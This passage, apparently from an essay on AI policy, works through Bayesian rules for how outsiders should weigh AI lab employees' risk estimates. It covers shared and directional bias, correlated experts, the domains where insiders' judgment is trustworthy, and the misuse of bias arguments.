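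With no bias, w is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds. The outsider moves up by 0.90 to −1.30, which is about 21%.

Suppose instead that the bias variance is 1.5, so insiders' shared error typically multiplies or divides the odds by about three and a half. Then w is 1 ÷ 3, and the outsider moves up by only 0.45 to −1.75, a probability of about 15%. Suspecting bias roughly halves the move, but the outsider still has reason to be more worried than before.

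Someone who has hardly thought about AI should change their estimate more. With a prior variance of 4, the same report from the same possibly biased insider would move their estimate to 21%.

The rule assumes that the insider's errors are unrelated to the outsider's. If both formed their views from the same papers, the insider's figure partly repeats evidence the outsider has already counted, so the outsider should move less toward it. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives a fuller model, with separate terms for each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and for the dependence between experts.

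### When many insiders agree

More than a thousand lab employees signed the July statement. If a thousand insiders all put the risk at 30%, their individual errors would almost cancel out, but a shared bias would remain.

| Insiders who say 30% | Outsider's new estimate, no bias | Outsider's new estimate, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 15% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 16% |

When insiders share a bias, the tenth adds very little and the thousandth adds practically nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and they found the limits on their value "remarkably low". In this example, the thousand insiders are worth one and a third insiders whose biases are unrelated.

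Two people with unrelated biases would therefore be more informative than the thousand. If a lab engineer and an academic both said 30%, and their possible biases were equally large but unrelated, the outsider should move to 18%. An official with time for two meetings should choose two people with different employers, incentives and friends.

Goldman also argues that a follower's agreement is evidence only if the follower would have been less likely to agree had the leader been wrong. Suppose a lab's chief scientist says that the risk is high, and an engineer agrees. If the engineer would agree 80% of the time whether or not the chief scientist is right, the agreement adds nothing. If that rate would fall to 40% when the chief scientist is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that the chief scientist is right, which would raise an estimate of 20% to 33%. The public disagreement between Coxon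 and Hubinger shows that lab staff aren't blind followers, but few of the July signatories explained how they had reached their views.

Explanations would help outsiders avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models experts whose information partly overlaps. Suppose ten employees have all seen one alarming test, each has also seen one piece of evidence that nobody else has, and all eleven pieces are equally strong. If the employees give only their estimates, an outsider can't tell how much of the alarm comes from the shared test, and by the model's formula the ten are worth about 1.8 independent experts. If they also explain their reasons, the outsider can count the shared test once and add the other ten pieces, which makes the employees worth 5.5 independent experts.

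Sometimes an outsider has no idea how far insiders' views depend on each other. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that in this situation, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best worst-case result is to rely on one source and ignore the rest. That is extreme advice for a legislator, who usually knows something about how the sources are related, but it shows that adding names to a list may not improve the result an outsider can guarantee.

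### When the likely bias has a direction

So far the outsider hasn't known which way insiders lean. Suppose the outsider expects insiders to understate the risk by one unit of log-odds, which divides the odds by 2.7. A report of 30% then suggests that the insider would have said 54% without the bias. The outsider should correct the report to 54% before applying the same weight of one-third.

| What the outsider expects | New estimate after hearing 30% | New estimate after hearing 3% |
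|---|---|---|
| Insiders understate the risk | 20% | 9% |
| No particular direction | 15% | 7% |
| Insiders overstate the risk | 11% | 5% |

A report that goes against the expected bias moves the outsider much further than one that goes with it. Voters seem to reason in a similar way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that endorsements of Democratic candidates had less influence when they came from left-leaning newspapers than from neutral or right-leaning ones. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008) reports that the unsurprising endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1% and the surprising ones by up to 3%.

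Speakers can exploit the trust people place in advice that seems to go against the adviser's interest. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, presents a model and experiment in which an adviser recommends one of two actions to someone who doesn't know whether the adviser secretly earns more from one of them. Unbiased advisers often recommended the other action, even when it was worse, because it made them look honest, and their listeners didn't discount that advice enough. A lab employee who knows that outsiders suspect staff of playing down the danger might likewise exaggerate it to seem independent. The results suggest that disclosing exactly what an adviser stands to gain helps, though it doesn't guarantee honest advice.

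Outsiders should expect the direction of the shift to depend on the claim and the speaker's role, since people who defend releases and people who look for dangers probably lean in opposite directions. An outsider who doesn't know the speaker's role should use the middle row of the table.

### What the insider is judging

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) was written by Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from two schools, one impressed by experts' intuition and the other suspicious of it. They agreed that people can develop skilled intuition only where events are predictable enough to learn from and they get prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters work in fairly predictable surroundings, unlike long-term political forecasters. AI staff can be in either position, depending on the question.

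Outsiders should defer to insiders most on what current models can do. Staff use the models every day and soon learn when they have misjudged one, and outside testers can often check their claims later. Kapoor and Narayanan, among the best-known critics of the industry's predictions, think it is a mistake to dismiss companies' own tests as puffery, though they also want independent evaluation. Test results also deserve more trust than a staff survey whose wording favours one answer, as the wording of the Claude Opus 4.6 survey did.

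Insiders' views on the speed of AI progress deserve a good deal of weight for the next year or two and less for later decades. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor pointed out in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry leaders had abruptly changed their story about whether bigger models would keep improving. They concluded that leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us". Since then, leaders' forecasts of AI's capabilities have been more accurate than most outsiders'. But the three also argued that better models translate only weakly into social and economic effects, and that claim has held up better so far. An engineer may know when a model will be able to do an accountant's work without knowing when firms will stop hiring accountants.

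Insiders have a harder time judging whether alignment will succeed. They know much more than outsiders about how labs train current models to behave and what goes wrong, which Shlegeris considers their most important private knowledge. Some employees told Shlegeris that this information had moderately changed their views on the risk, while others said it had made little difference. But nobody has practiced aligning superintelligence, so no insider, calm or frightened, has learned from feedback on it. An outsider should treat a bare estimate with caution and ask for the evidence behind it, such as how often a method has failed as models became more capable.

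Insiders also have evidence about how far to trust their lab that outsiders can hardly get, such as how managers react when a model misbehaves. But insiders' interests and loyalties are also strongest on this question. People who distrust a lab are more likely to turn down its job offers or leave, so praise from those who remain should move an outsider only a little. Criticism from a current employee should usually count for more. A former employee may have seen just as much, but may also want to justify leaving. Most employees can compare their lab with its rivals only by hearsay, though Coxon has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

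Which risks society should accept is a question of values, and knowing how to train a model gives insiders no special standing to answer it. Suppose an insider and an outsider agree that a five-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, but would also hold back medicines that could save five million lives a year. In expectation, the delay would cause 25 million deaths and prevent about 160 million, so someone who counts only expected deaths among people alive today would choose it. Someone whose child needs one of those medicines might oppose it. A third person might say that no company may impose even an 8% risk on people who never agreed to it.

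Insiders can still correct an outsider's estimates, for example by explaining that a delay would reduce the risk less than the outsider thought. But people who accept jobs at labs may be more willing than most to gamble on large benefits, and some will profit from the gamble. A Reuters Institute paper (2026) on journalism and expertise observes that expertise both enables and undermines democracy, and that democracy needs adversarial exchanges rather than quiet consensus. Officials who let lab staff decide how much risk is tolerable would be giving them a choice that belongs to everyone who bears the risk.

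### Dismissing people by their motives

An outsider can misuse this reasoning to ignore anything unwelcome. In the rule above, an outsider who chose a bias variance of 100 would barely move from 10% after a report of 30%, and the formula doesn't rule out that choice. Almost anyone's motives can look suspicious, so an outsider could find a reason to dismiss everyone. A worried employee might be promoting the company, a calm one protecting their shares, an academic defending a career and a campaigner seeking donations.

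A person's stake in a question can also be a reason to listen to them. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) gives the example of King Edward and a Jewish person debating whether to expel all the Jews from England. The Jewish person is more biased by the dictionary definition, but it would be pretty bad to discount their opinion for that reason. Everyone has a stake in whether AI causes extinction, so having one can't disqualify a person from speaking about it.

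One safeguard is to choose the bias variance before hearing an insider's estimate, and to use the same figure whether the estimate is alarming or reassuring. An outsider who starts at 10% and allows for bias should move to 15% if the insider says 30%, and to 7% if the insider says 3%. If they allow for bias only when the estimate is alarming, the 3% estimate will move them to between 4% and 5%, which is lower than the evidence justifies. Allowing for bias only when the estimate is reassuring would make them too worried.

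A better safeguard is to examine the argument. The blogger Ben Kuhn asks why anyone would argue about an opponent's biases when they could argue about the facts. Kuhn adds that accusing people of bias makes them defensive and makes it harder for them to change their minds. If a lab employee cites a published test that other researchers can repeat, the employee's shares don't affect whether the result is correct.

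Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the material that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment. Motives can also affect which results an employee presents, even if the employee describes each one accurately. Outsiders can ask what the other results were, or ask the employee for the strongest evidence against their own view.
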